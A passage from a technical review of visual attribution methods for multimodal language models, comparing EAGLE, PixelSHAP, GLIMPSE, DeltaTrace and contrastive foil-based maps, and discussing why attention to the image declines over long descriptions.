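A search for "red" selects the back cushion, a search for "sofa" selects the armrest, and a search for the phrase selects the seat, which is in neither of the other maps. The mask that Xing and colleagues optimise behaves the same way, because its penalty on area means that including one region leaves less room for others. Anyone who uses such a method has to choose the unit before computing the map, and has to run a new search to explain a different unit.

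### EAGLE's region search

EAGLE is the clearest example of such a search. It first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar size whose borders follow colour edges, so that a patch is less likely to contain parts of two objects. It gets the best results with 64 superpixels. The user then picks the output tokens to explain, and the text stays fixed throughout.

For any set of regions $S$, EAGLE calculates two scores. The insight score shows the model only those regions and adds up the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The necessity score hides those regions, shows everything else, and adds up how far each probability falls short of 1. The search maximises the total:

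$$F(S) = \sum_{t} P(y_t \mid S, q, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t} \left[ 1 - P(y_t \mid V \setminus S, q, y_{<t}) \right]$$

$V$ is the full set of regions, and $V \setminus S$ is the picture without $S$. If "red" and "sofa" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 when only the seat is visible, the insight score is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4 when only the seat is missing, the necessity score is (1 - 0.3) + (1 - 0.4) = 1.3, and the total is 2.4.

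Trying every possible set would take far too long, so EAGLE searches greedily. It tries each region alone and keeps the one with the highest total. Then it tries adding each remaining region to that one, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all the regions. With $n$ regions this takes $\frac{1}{2}n^2 + \frac{1}{2}n$ trials, or 2,080 for 64 regions, and each trial scores two altered images.

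The heatmap comes from this ranking. According to the algorithm in the supplement, each region's value is the previous region's value minus the size of the change in $F$ when the new region is added. The order of the colours is therefore meaningful, but the gaps between them are harder to interpret. For example, if the second region adds a lot of support, it ends up much paler than the first, even though both matter.

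Using both scores works better than using either alone. For captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the insight score alone left insertion almost unchanged (0.698, against 0.701 with both scores) but worsened deletion from 0.460 to 0.525. The necessity score alone kept deletion at 0.461 but lowered insertion to 0.618. Regions that are sufficient to produce a phrase are not always necessary for it. If a room has two sofas, for example, either may be enough to produce "sofa", so removing one may change nothing.

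### Results on one-sentence captions

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They measured insertion and deletion over three sets of tokens, namely all the tokens of a caption, the sensitive tokens alone, and single words that name labelled objects. The baselines were the mask search of Xing and colleagues, a gradient method called LLaVA-CAM, and, for single words only, TAM. For LLaVA-1.5, each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better):

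| Tokens | EAGLE | Mask search | LLaVA-CAM | TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole caption | 0.597 / 0.455 | 0.529 / 0.517 | 0.530 / 0.532 | n/a |
| sensitive tokens | 0.534 / 0.281 | 0.410 / 0.382 | 0.412 / 0.412 | n/a |
| object words | 0.640 / 0.205 | 0.409 / 0.381 | 0.406 / 0.404 | 0.386 / 0.416 |

The gap between EAGLE's two scores is 0.14 for the whole caption and 0.43 for object words. Tokens like "on" and "a" flatten both curves for a whole caption, so the larger gap for object words doesn't show that EAGLE explains words better than sentences.

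LLaVA-CAM's deletion and insertion scores for whole captions are worrying because they are nearly equal, at 0.530 and 0.532. Removing regions from the top of a ranking leaves the same partial images as inserting them from the bottom, so if both tests fill the gaps with the same background, a ranking's deletion score equals the insertion score of its reverse. In that case, reversing LLaVA-CAM's ranking would barely change either score.

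EAGLE has a built-in advantage in the tests because its two scores add up the probabilities of the chosen tokens with regions shown and hidden, and the tests average these same probabilities. The mask search maximises the summed log probabilities of the tokens that it selects itself, which is slightly different from what the tests measure.

Pointing accuracy, a more independent check, measures how often the highest point of a word's map falls on the object the word names. With LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's peak fell inside the object's box 80.5% of the time and inside its exact outline 77.9% of the time. The mask search scored 66.2% and 55.8%, and TAM only 18.2% and 14.3%. TAM's accuracy depends heavily on the model, though. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B it reached 53.7% and 40.6%, against 77.9% and 73.8% for EAGLE. A faithful map may highlight something outside the object, as the argument about cars and roads showed,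 but for plain object words it is reassuring when the peak falls on the object most of the time.

These captions are also much shorter than the descriptions people get from an assistant. The prompt called for one factual sentence of no more than 20 words, mentioning only what was clearly visible. No result in this set shows how a summed score behaves over several paragraphs.

EAGLE is slow. It needed 258 seconds for an average LLaVA-1.5 caption, 436 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and more than 13 minutes with InternVL3.5 4B. The mask search took between 36 and 63 seconds on these models, and TAM explained a word in under five seconds. But EAGLE needs far less memory than the mask search (about 18 gigabytes against 97 on Qwen2.5-VL 7B) because it never computes gradients. Cutting the picture into 36 regions instead of 64 would reduce the trials from 2,080 to 666. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, this lowered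 insertion only from 0.701 to 0.687 and left deletion practically the same, so the coarser map seems the better choice for many purposes.

Another weakness of greedy search is that it never takes back an early choice. Suppose a cushion alone gives "sofa" a probability of 0.4, and the left and right halves of the sofa give 0.3 each. The search picks the cushion. The two halves together would give 0.9, but the cushion with either half gives only 0.5, so the search has already missed the best pair. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search directly for the best set of a fixed size. Their method, TRACE, draws random sets of exactly $k$ regions, scores them, and makes regions that recur in the best sets more likely to be drawn. Its result can serve as the final map or as a better starting point for the greedy ranking.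 They also describe an earlier method, PhaseWin, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square, and which does worse than greedy search mainly where the superpixels break up the evidence.

In one example, starting from the TRACE set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. But the tests on multimodal models used yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, with the first token of the answer as the target. It is still unknown whether the gains carry over to a target that sums twenty caption tokens.

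### Scoring a caption by its meaning

All the scores so far reward the model for repeating the exact words. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, which later work has followed. They argued that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine, so no collection of token maps can explain the sentence.

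Their method hides some regions and lets the model write a new caption. As in the later PixelSHAP, the target score is the similarity in meaning between the original caption $c$ and the new caption $c'$. It is the cosine of the angle between their meaning vectors, or embeddings, and equals 1 when these point in the same direction:

$$s = \cos\left(E(c), E(c')\right)$$

Repeating this for many combinations of regions gives the data for estimating each region's Shapley value. There are $2^M$ combinations of $M$ regions, so 11 regions require 2,048 captions. With so few regions, their shape matters a great deal. A square grid may split a drinking glass across several squares, so Cafagna and colleagues derive regions from the captioning model's own vision network, by grouping positions where its internal features behave alike.

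Their second argument, that explaining tokens one by one takes too much computation, is weaker. They assume a separate round of Shapley estimation for every token. But when the text is fixed, a single run of the model on a masked image gives the probabilities of all the tokens, so one set of 2,048 masked images would serve for every word and phrase. Generating 2,048 new captions takes more computation because the model must produce each one token by token.

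Fourteen researchers rated the maps as explanations of 40 answers about photographs, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The proposed regions did somewhat better than the grid for detail (2.18 against 2.46) and satisfaction (2.32 against 2.51), and about the same for completeness (2.50 against 2.48). The raters often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, both kinds of map used the same meaning-based score, so the study compares ways to divide a picture and offers no evidence that scoring by meaning explains a caption better than scoring by words.

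The approach is attractive for commercial models that return text but no probabilities. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) used the distance between embedded answers to draw maps for GPT-Vision. For a question about the speed of two cars, the map fell almost entirely on the left car, although comparing their speeds should involve both. The paper showed only a few examples and did not measure how faithful the maps were.

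Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP more systematically. The method uses a detector and a segmentation model to find the objects it hides. GPT-4o wrote a question about each COCO photograph and named the object that one must look at to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 60.6% of cases when explaining GPT-4o's answers, 67.5% when explaining Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 49.8% when explaining LLaVA-1.5's. Always choosing the most central object would have succeeded in 37.5% of cases. PixelSHAP's average time per image ranged from 15 to 74 seconds, depending mostly on how fast the model answers.

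How an object is hidden affects the result. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may still recognise, while covering a full rectangle may also hide its neighbours. The best of Goldshmidt's versions covered the rectangle but left other objects inside it visible. A harder problem is that the test scores a map against the object the model *should* have used, which may not be the one it did use. If LLaVA-1.5 answered from the wrong object, a faithful map would count as a failure, so the lower figure for LLaVA-1.5 may reflect the model as much as the method. The questions were also about single objects, so they are a poor substitute for a description that mentions ten.

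The only direct comparison between scoring by words and scoring by meaning comes from text-only experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They checked how similar the maps were and tested each map on three measures, including measures that differed from the score it was built to explain. Maps from log-probabilities did well on all three, and the researchers recommend using log-probabilities wherever they are available. Of the alternatives, BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors, came closest.

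Yet when they showed 88 machine-learning practitioners explanations of news summaries, significantly more thought the BERTScore maps were faithful. People can't observe what a model relied on, so this result only shows which explanations look convincing. It does suggest that readers think of a summary in terms of its meaning and judge explanations accordingly.

### Weighting the tokens of a response

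Another option is to keep the exact words and give them different weights. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, computes a map $R_t$ for every token of a response and combines them:

$$R = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t \, a_t}{\sum_k p_k \, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave the token, and $a_t$ measures how strongly the token draws on the user's prompt. To make each token's map, the method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive part, and accumulates the result through the layers, with later layers counting more. A complete explanation takes one backward pass per token, so it takes much less compute than a region search. The method removes negative values before it adds the maps, so the combined map differs from the one the same procedure would give for the summed score.

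On questions answered by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, GLIMPSE clearly beat the older attention and gradient methods. When the test removed up to 30% of the patches, GLIMPSE's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.617, against 0.719 for the best of the others, and its insertion score (higher is better) was 0.424, against 0.321. But maps of where people looked did better on both, scoring 0.589 and 0.502. These maps contain no information about the model, yet they predicted its behaviour better than GLIMPSE did, so GLIMPSE must still be missing a good deal of what matters to the model's answers.

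There is less evidence for the weights themselves. When Shen removed both weights, the average standardised value of the map at the places where people looked most fell from 1.014 to 0.780. This score measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness, and the insertion and deletion tests did not include the unweighted version.

The weights may also be poorly suited to descriptions. A token often has a high probability because the earlier text made it easy to predict. In the da Vinci answer, "inci" would get a high confidence weight, although its probability hardly depends on the painting. The log-likelihood ratio, which ignores such tokens, would rank the tokens in nearly the opposite order. The second weight makes sense when the prompt is a question, since words that address it deserve more attention, but "Describe this image" gives the words of a description very little to align with.

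In one of Shen's examples, a model was asked what was in some dishes and mentioned noodles that were not there. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region without any, but that region contributed little to the final map because the model had given the word a low probability. Shen presents this as a strength, and it is one for someone who wants a clean summary of the answer. But the weighting also hides the error, as a selection rule does when it discards an invented "cat", and only the separate token map reveals it.

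### Signed contributions that add up

Another advantage of a summed log-probability is that it can be divided exactly. For "red sofa", the total to explain is 2.01. Ideally, each region would receive a positive or negative share, and the shares would sum to this total. A map with shares of 1.5 for the seat, 0.8 for the armrest and −0.29 for a blue cushion would then show how much each region counts for or against the phrase.

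Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, explain a complete response as one unit for text-only models. They score the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by a neutral token. The difference between the two summed log-probabilities is the amount to attribute. Ordinary gradients can't divide it exactly because they describe tiny changes, and replacing a word causes a large one.

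DeltaTrace instead works backward through the model and splits the actual change at each operation between the quantities that caused it. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.5, a change of 1.3. DeltaTrace multiplies each quantity's change by the average of the other quantity, which assigns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the weight and 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 to the value, for a total of 1.3. Gradients taken at the original input, where the weight is 0.5 and the value is 3, would assign 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 1.9.

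With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The largest gain was in mathematics, where it scored 0.232 against 0.349 for the next best method, FlashTrace (lower is better). FlashTrace scored best on the three tasks that require the model to look up several different keys in one response. DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass per explanation, however long the response is. Nobody has yet shown that DeltaTrace works as well on images, where a neutral replacement is harder to define and neighbouring patches carry much of the same information.

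Signed shares can also cancel. If a patch adds 1 to the log-probability of "red" and subtracts 1 from that of "brown", its share for the whole description is zero, the same as for a patch with no effect. The total is still correct, but a blank area on a whole-text map does not prove that the model did not use that part of the image.

### Paraphrases and blended claims

Exact-word scores penalize paraphrases. Suppose that hiding one end of a sofa makes the model more likely to say "couch", so that the probability of "sofa" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while that of "couch" rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The log-probability of "sofa" drops by 0.92, which makes the hidden end look like important evidence for the claim, even though the combined probability of the two words is still 0.8. Longer texts can express the same content in more ways, so their scores depend more on wording.

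Scoring by meaning removes this problem but can give high scores to descriptions that are wrong. "The dog has a blue collar" and "The dog has a red collar" differ by one word, and a general-purpose embedding may place them very close together. Hiding the collar could then make the description false while barely lowering the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried a score from a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Such a score should in principle stay high when "couch" replaces "sofa" and drop when "red" replaces "blue", but they tested it only on text.

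A map of the whole description blends its claims, whichever score one uses. In the dog example, it would highlight the dog, the sofa and the collar without showing which region supports which statement. If the collar is really green, the map does not show that "blue" was a mistake. Small details also affect the score less as the text grows. When the probability of "blue" falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the mean probability of the sixteen tokens falls by 0.03. In a description of 200 tokens, the mean falls by 0.0025, and small accidental changes in the other tokens can easily outweigh that.

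Separate maps for "a brown dog", "a red sofa" and "a blue collar" avoid most of this blending. With gradients or Shapley values of log-probabilities, making them only requires regrouping the existing token maps. EAGLE would need a new search for each phrase, which would take roughly thirteen minutes for a description of two short sentences at its speed on LLaVA-1.5.

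## What does asking "why this word and not that one" add?

A map for "sofa" shows everything in the photograph that makes the word more likely, and much of that would make "bench" more likely too. Only the evidence that favors "sofa" over "bench" explains why the model wrote one and not the other. Philosophers made this point about explanation long before language models existed. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) retells the philosopher Garfinkel's example of a journalist who asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton replies that the money is there, which explains why he robs banks and not other places, but not why he robs at all.

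In contrastive attribution, the target score is the score of the written word minus the score of an alternative word, the foil. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) extended Grad-CAM to produce maps for the question "Why P, rather than Q?" in image classifiers. A language model has tens of thousands of possible foils at every step, so choosing one needs more care.

### What cancels and what remains

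With log-probabilities, the difference has a convenient form. Each log-probability is the word's logit minus the same normalising term, so subtracting one from the other removes that term:

$$\log P(\text{sofa}) - \log P(\text{bench}) = \left(z_{\text{sofa}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}\right) - \left(z_{\text{bench}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}\right) = z_{\text{sofa}} - z_{\text{bench}}$$

It therefore makes no difference whether one starts from logits or log-probabilities, and no third word can affect the result. Suppose the model has written "A brown dog lies on a red", and someone hides parts of the photograph while the text stays fixed:

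| Image | Logit of "sofa" | Logit of "bench" | Difference | Odds of "sofa" over "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| armrest hidden | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| living-room floor hidden | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |

Hiding the floor lowers the logits of "sofa" and "bench" by 1 each. A map for "sofa" alone would therefore highlight the floor, even though the difference between the two logits doesn't change. The armrest accounts for all of the model's preference for "sofa" over "bench".

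The floor may still matter to a different contrast. If a third candidate, "blanket", has a logit of 7.0 whether or not the floor is visible, hiding the floor reduces the lead of "sofa" over "blanket" from 1 to 0. If these are the only three candidates, the probability of "sofa" also falls, from 0.63 to 0.45.

This example also shows what an ordinary log-probability map contains. Its gradient is an average of the contrasts with every word in the vocabulary, weighted by how probable each word is:

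$$\nabla \log P(w) = \sum_v P(v)\left(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_v\right)$$

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the equivalent point about image classifiers, where a map computed from a class's probability is already a weighted contrast, but one from its logit is not. If "bench" were the only serious competitor to "sofa", the log-probability map and the contrastive map would have nearly the same pattern. Choosing a foil helps most when several kinds of competitor are mixed together.

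### Tests on GPT-2

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that this mixing makes ordinary maps uninformative for language models. In its example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary map highlights "from", which explains little except why the next word ends in "-ing". The map highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

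They adapted three existing methods. Let $q(y_t \mid x)$ be the model's score for the written token, $q(y_f \mid x)$ its score for the foil, and $x_i$ the vector of input token $i$. The gradient of the difference is

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\left[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\right]$$

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of this gradient's components, and contrastive gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector:

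$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

Contrastive erasure removes the token, giving the input $x_{\neg i}$, and compares how far the two scores fall:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \left[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\right]$$

The table for the sofa example applies erasure to image regions instead of tokens. The armrest scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the floor scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive map is the written word's map minus the foil's, so one can compute a map for each candidate word and subtract them afterwards. Subtracting maps doesn't work for the gradient norm, which has no sign, or for methods like Grad-CAM, whose maps discard negative values.

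To check the maps, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word decides between them. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" rules out "himself". They ranked the input tokens by attribution and averaged the inverse of the rank of the first deciding token, so a perfect method scores 1. These are three of the results for gradient × input on GPT-2:

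| Example and foil | Random map | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Katherine can't help **herself**" (himself) | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 |
| "A sketch of lights **doesn't** appear" (don't) | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| "Phillip was lifting this **mouse**" (mice) | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 |

In the first two rows, the ordinary map does worse than a random one. The result reverses in the third row, probably because the deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the predicted one. Ordinary gradient × input tends to highlight the last token whatever the question, so here it highlights the right word by accident. For most of the methods, the contrast helped more when the deciding word was farther from the prediction.

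Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had scored higher. The students were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient × input map and 65.6% with a contrastive one. With erasure maps, adding the contrast raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small, and choosing between two words is a task that suits contrastive maps. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance with any of the maps.

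Their third experiment is the most useful for choosing foils. For each word in a set of common words, they computed contrastive maps against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. The foils for "he" included a group of feminine words such as "she", "her" and "herself". For "black", one group contained colours and another contained nationalities and regions, such as "Chinese" and "European". So the evidence for a word depends on the kind of alternative it is compared with, and foils of the same kind tend to share similar evidence.

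### Dividing the logit difference among the inputs

Gradients and erasure measure how the difference responds to a change. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, instead split up the calculation that produces it. The model computes a word's logit by multiplying its final internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a vector $\mathbf{u}_w$ for that word, so the contrast is

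$$z_w - z_f = \mathbf{x} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_w - \mathbf{u}_f)$$

The final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's layers, and each attention layer's contribution is a sum over positions in the text. Multiplying each position's contribution by $\mathbf{u}_w - \mathbf{u}_f$ shows how much that position adds to the contrast. But by the middle layers, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each vector comes from each token and divide the position's score in those proportions. If one position adds 10 logits and another adds 4, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

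On similar grammatical tests, these maps found the deciding words more reliably than all three of Yin and Neubig's methods, especially when the words were far from the prediction. The shares may not add up to the whole difference, because the model's feed-forward blocks also change the logits and the method doesn't assign that part to input tokens. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other debugging tools.

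In an assistant that reads image tokens as part of its input, the same arithmetic would give each image token a positive or negative share. The closest experiment was on translation, where the model also writes text from a separate input. Using layerwise contributions to a word's logit to match source words to their translations gave an error rate of 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights. This test did not use foils.

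### Choosing the foil

The most obvious foil is the runner-up, the word with the second-highest score. Picking it requires no human judgement, and it was the model's closest alternative. But the runner-up to "sofa" may well be "couch", and then the map explains a choice between synonyms. After "The dog has a", the runner-up to "blue" could be "collar". The contrast is then about whether to mention the colour, and the collar's pixels may support both words equally.

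A foil from the same category avoids this. For colours, one can even use the whole category:

$$\log P(\text{blue}) - \log \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{other colours}} P(c)$$

The normalising term cancels here too. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) uses a similar idea to test what individual image tokens support. For an attribute such as "yellow", it measures the share of other values in the category that rank lower. It treats variants of a word with different capitals or spacing as the same word. Objects have no closed list of alternatives, so it compares "car" with the rest of the vocabulary.

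*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) has sensible rules for writing foils by hand or with a language model, although it uses them for another purpose. Each foil changes one thing ("a brown horse" becomes "a white horse"), stays about as specific as the original, and avoids swapping synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa". *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) describes a ready-made set, FOIL-COCO, which pairs each correct caption with one that has a single wrong noun.

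Foils generated by a model may be less reliable than those from a fixed list. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scored how well a model's written explanation of its answer ruled out the alternatives. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the average score was 0.258 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. On open-ended questions from blind and low-vision users, where a language model had to generate the alternatives, the difference was −0.001. The questions and photographs also differed between the two sets, so the foils may not be the only cause. The study also tested written explanations, not heatmaps.

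Often the person asking supplies the foil. If the collar is really green, "why blue and not green?" is the natural question, even if "green" ranked far below second place. The logit difference can be computed for any pair of words, but it can change a lot even when the output was never close to changing. If hiding a region raises the foil's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 while "blue" stays at 0.9, the logit difference falls by 2.3, more than it does when the armrest disappears in the sofa example.

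A foil can also be a whole phrase, but then less of the calculation cancels. When both phrases start with the same word, as in "red sofa" and "red bench", the probability of "red" cancels and only the probabilities of "sofa" and "bench" matter. With "blue collar" and "green collar", the two probabilities of "collar" remain because each depends on a different preceding word.

Phrases of different lengths are also hard to compare, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A longer, more specific foil therefore usually scores lower regardless of the picture. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens can overcorrect. Suppose a model gives "Leon" a probability of 0.1 and the other four pieces of "Leonardo da Vinci" probabilities close to 1, while "Monet" is a single token with a probability of 0.3. Monet has the higher total log-probability (−1.2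 against −2.3), but Leonardo has the higher average (−0.46 against −1.2), only because four predictable pieces dilute the uncertain one. A map of the averages would also give evidence about "Leon" one-fifth the weight of evidence about "Monet". Foils with the same number of tokens avoid these problems. Where none exist, comparing the names at the first token where they differ is safer.

Language alone may favour the written word, so a positive contrast doesn't show that the picture favours it. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) separates the influence of language from that of the picture by computing the margin between "yes" and "no" twice, with the real image and with a plain grey one. In the same way, if "sofa" leads "bench" by 1.5 with the photograph and by 1.2 with the grey image, the photograph added only 0.3. In 10,791 cases where the correct answer to a question about an attribute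 was "no", the margin with the real image predicted wrong "yes" answers better than the grey-image margin did. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from how the model processes the picture, and a contrastive map could help locate them.

### Regions that support another word more

Averaging over many foils can obscure the one that matters. Suppose hiding a region lowers the score of "sofa" by 2.0 and the scores of its three foils by 0.5 ("bench"), 0 ("table") and 2.5 ("armchair"). The average drop for the foils is 1.0, so the region looks specific to "sofa", even though it supports "armchair" more.

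Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Foils*, measured how often this happens in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method they audited divides each picture into eight regions and selects the one whose removal lowers the score of the target object most. They then checked the selected region against the class whose score fell furthest:

$$\text{margin} = d_{\text{target}} - \max_{f} d_f$$

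Here $d$ is the drop in a class's score when the region is removed. Liu and colleagues looked at regions that overlapped the target object and exceeded the average foil. The margin was negative for 64% to 65% of these regions on COCO photographs and for 41% to 42% on VOC, a smaller set.

When Liu and colleagues excluded as foils all the classes that annotators had marked as present in the picture, such as a person sitting on the sofa, the failure rates fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. Choosing a different region also rarely helped. None of the eight regions passed in more than 92% of the COCO failures and about 70% of the VOC failures.

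This test is demanding because a target fails if any one of 79 foils on COCO, or 19 on VOC, falls further than it does. The worst foil may be a class that CLIP scored low from the start, so a failure doesn't mean that CLIP nearly chose that class. Near-ties explain only some of the failures, since about 60% of the COCO regions still failed when the foil had to fall at least 0.1 logits further than the target. CLIP doesn't write descriptions, so these rates may not carry over to an assistant that does. Still, the result is a good reason to check a map for "sofa" against several similar words before treating it as evidence for a sofa in particular.

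### Explaining the answer the model should have given

Chen and colleagues used a foil differently, to study errors on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. When a model answered wrongly, they ran EAGLE's region search on the probability of the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", as the first token. The search finds regions that affect this probability, including those whose removal raises it.

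They then removed regions step by step and had the model answer again. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best competing method on each of the three models they tested. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly behind a fork, and found it once the head of the fork was removed. This is stronger evidence than a map that merely looks reasonable, because the model writes a new answer, but it requires someone to know already that the original answer is wrong.

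"No" is a foil here, but Chen and colleagues explain its probability without subtracting anything for "Yes", so the target score isn't a contrast. This makes little difference with this prompt, which requires one of the two words. If "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability, any image that makes "No" more probable also improves its odds against "Yes".

In a description, many words share the probability, so a map for the foil alone can differ from a map for the contrast between the two words. Suppose that revealing a cushion raises the probability of "bench", the foil, from 0.05 to 0.08 and that of "sofa" from 0.2 to 0.6. A map for "bench" alone would show the cushion as evidence for "bench". But the odds of "sofa" over "bench" rise from 4 to 7.5, so the contrast map correctly shows it as evidence for "sofa" over "bench".

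### Do people explain by contrast?

Advocates of contrastive maps often argue that the maps resemble the way people explain things. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this with 100 short biographies of medical workers. Some annotators marked the words that showed why a person was, say, a nurse, and others marked the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. The contrastive question produced shorter selections, four words on average instead of eight. But the two kinds of selection agreed with each other about as well as selections by annotators who had answered the same question.

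The models' contrastive and ordinary maps also matched the human selections about equally well, whichever question the annotators had answered. For two-way sentiment classification, the two kinds of map were almost identical. They were more alike when the model's confidence in its answer was higher.

These results weaken the claim that contrasts are more natural, but they matter less for descriptions because the tasks had between two and eight labels, so an ordinary map had few kinds of evidence to mix. On the biographies, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.88 to 0.93 for the classifier RoBERTa, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its label as text. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrasts are more useful for text generation. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on free-form text.

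More recent work suggests that contrasts help with some errors if a good foil exists. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures of text-only Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token in each answer, then looked for a foil, a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. They found no such foil for 37% to 68% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, which was the main reason they excluded cases.

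For most of the remaining failures in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent, the input map alone revealed a plausible cause. In one case, a small model wrote a comma despite instructions to avoid them. With "and" as the foil, the map showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against the comma, whereas it did in a larger model. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. Most of the important tokens stayed the same when the foil changed, with an average of 7.5 of the top ten unchanged across 12 cases with three other foils each.

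### When earlier text has already ruled out the foil

A contrast at a late word can be large but barely depend on the picture. With "cat" as the foil for the second "dog" in the example description, the logits for "dog" and "cat" might be 12.0 and 4.0 with the photograph. With the dog hidden, they might be 11.8 and 4.1, because the first sentence already mentions a dog. The contrast falls only from 8.0 to 7.7, so the map has just 0.3 to distribute.

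A better place to ask is the first position where the two descriptions would differ. At the first "dog", hiding the animal might reduce the contrast with "cat" from 5.0 to 0.5, a drop large enough for a map to explain. Tan and colleagues apply the same principle by looking for the earliest wrong token. They leave to future work contrasts between whole phrases or reasoning steps, which might capture errors that build up gradually.

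No published work appears to test contrastive maps on long image descriptions. The nearest evidence comes from single grammatical choices, yes-or-no questions and text-only tasks. The text-only inputs in the agent benchmark averaged more than 12,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't prevent the calculation. But the later a word comes in a description, the more often the earlier text will have ruled out the obvious foils.

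Moving to an earlier word doesn't always solve this. If the description ends with "so it is probably someone's pet", a user might ask why the model wrote "pet" and not "stray". The earlier words "sofa" and "collar" both favour "pet", but the model chose each for separate reasons and from separate alternatives, so no single earlier position contains the choice between a pet and a stray.

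## Why does attribution to the image fall as the description grows?

Maps for late words often show little attribution to the image, with or without a foil. Researchers have mostly studied this decline through attention weights, which are easy to record at every step. Each layer of the language model has several attention heads. When the model writes a token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on. The image's share is the weight that goes to image tokens. If that share is 0.2, the other 0.8 goes to the prompt, the text written so far and any marker tokens in the input.

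### How far the image's share falls

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured the share of attention given to the image while eight models described the same 500 COCO photographs in detail. They averaged this share over all layers and heads, and divided each description into 20 equal parts to compare descriptions of different lengths. Between the first part and the last, the share fell by 53% in InternVL3, by 80% in LLaVA-OneVision, and by amounts in between in five other models. In InstructBLIP it fell by only 26%. In each model, between 91.1% and 99.5% of the heads gave the image less attention in the last fifth of the text than in the first, so a few unusual heads can't explain the fall.

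Much of the drop seems to happen near the start. InternVL3's average share fell by only 19% from the first half of its descriptions to the second, from 16.5% to 13.3%. This fits with *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, which places the peak within the first few tens of tokens. The 20 parts also differ greatly in length between models, since Qwen3-VL's descriptions averaged 324 words and LLaVA-1.5's only 84.

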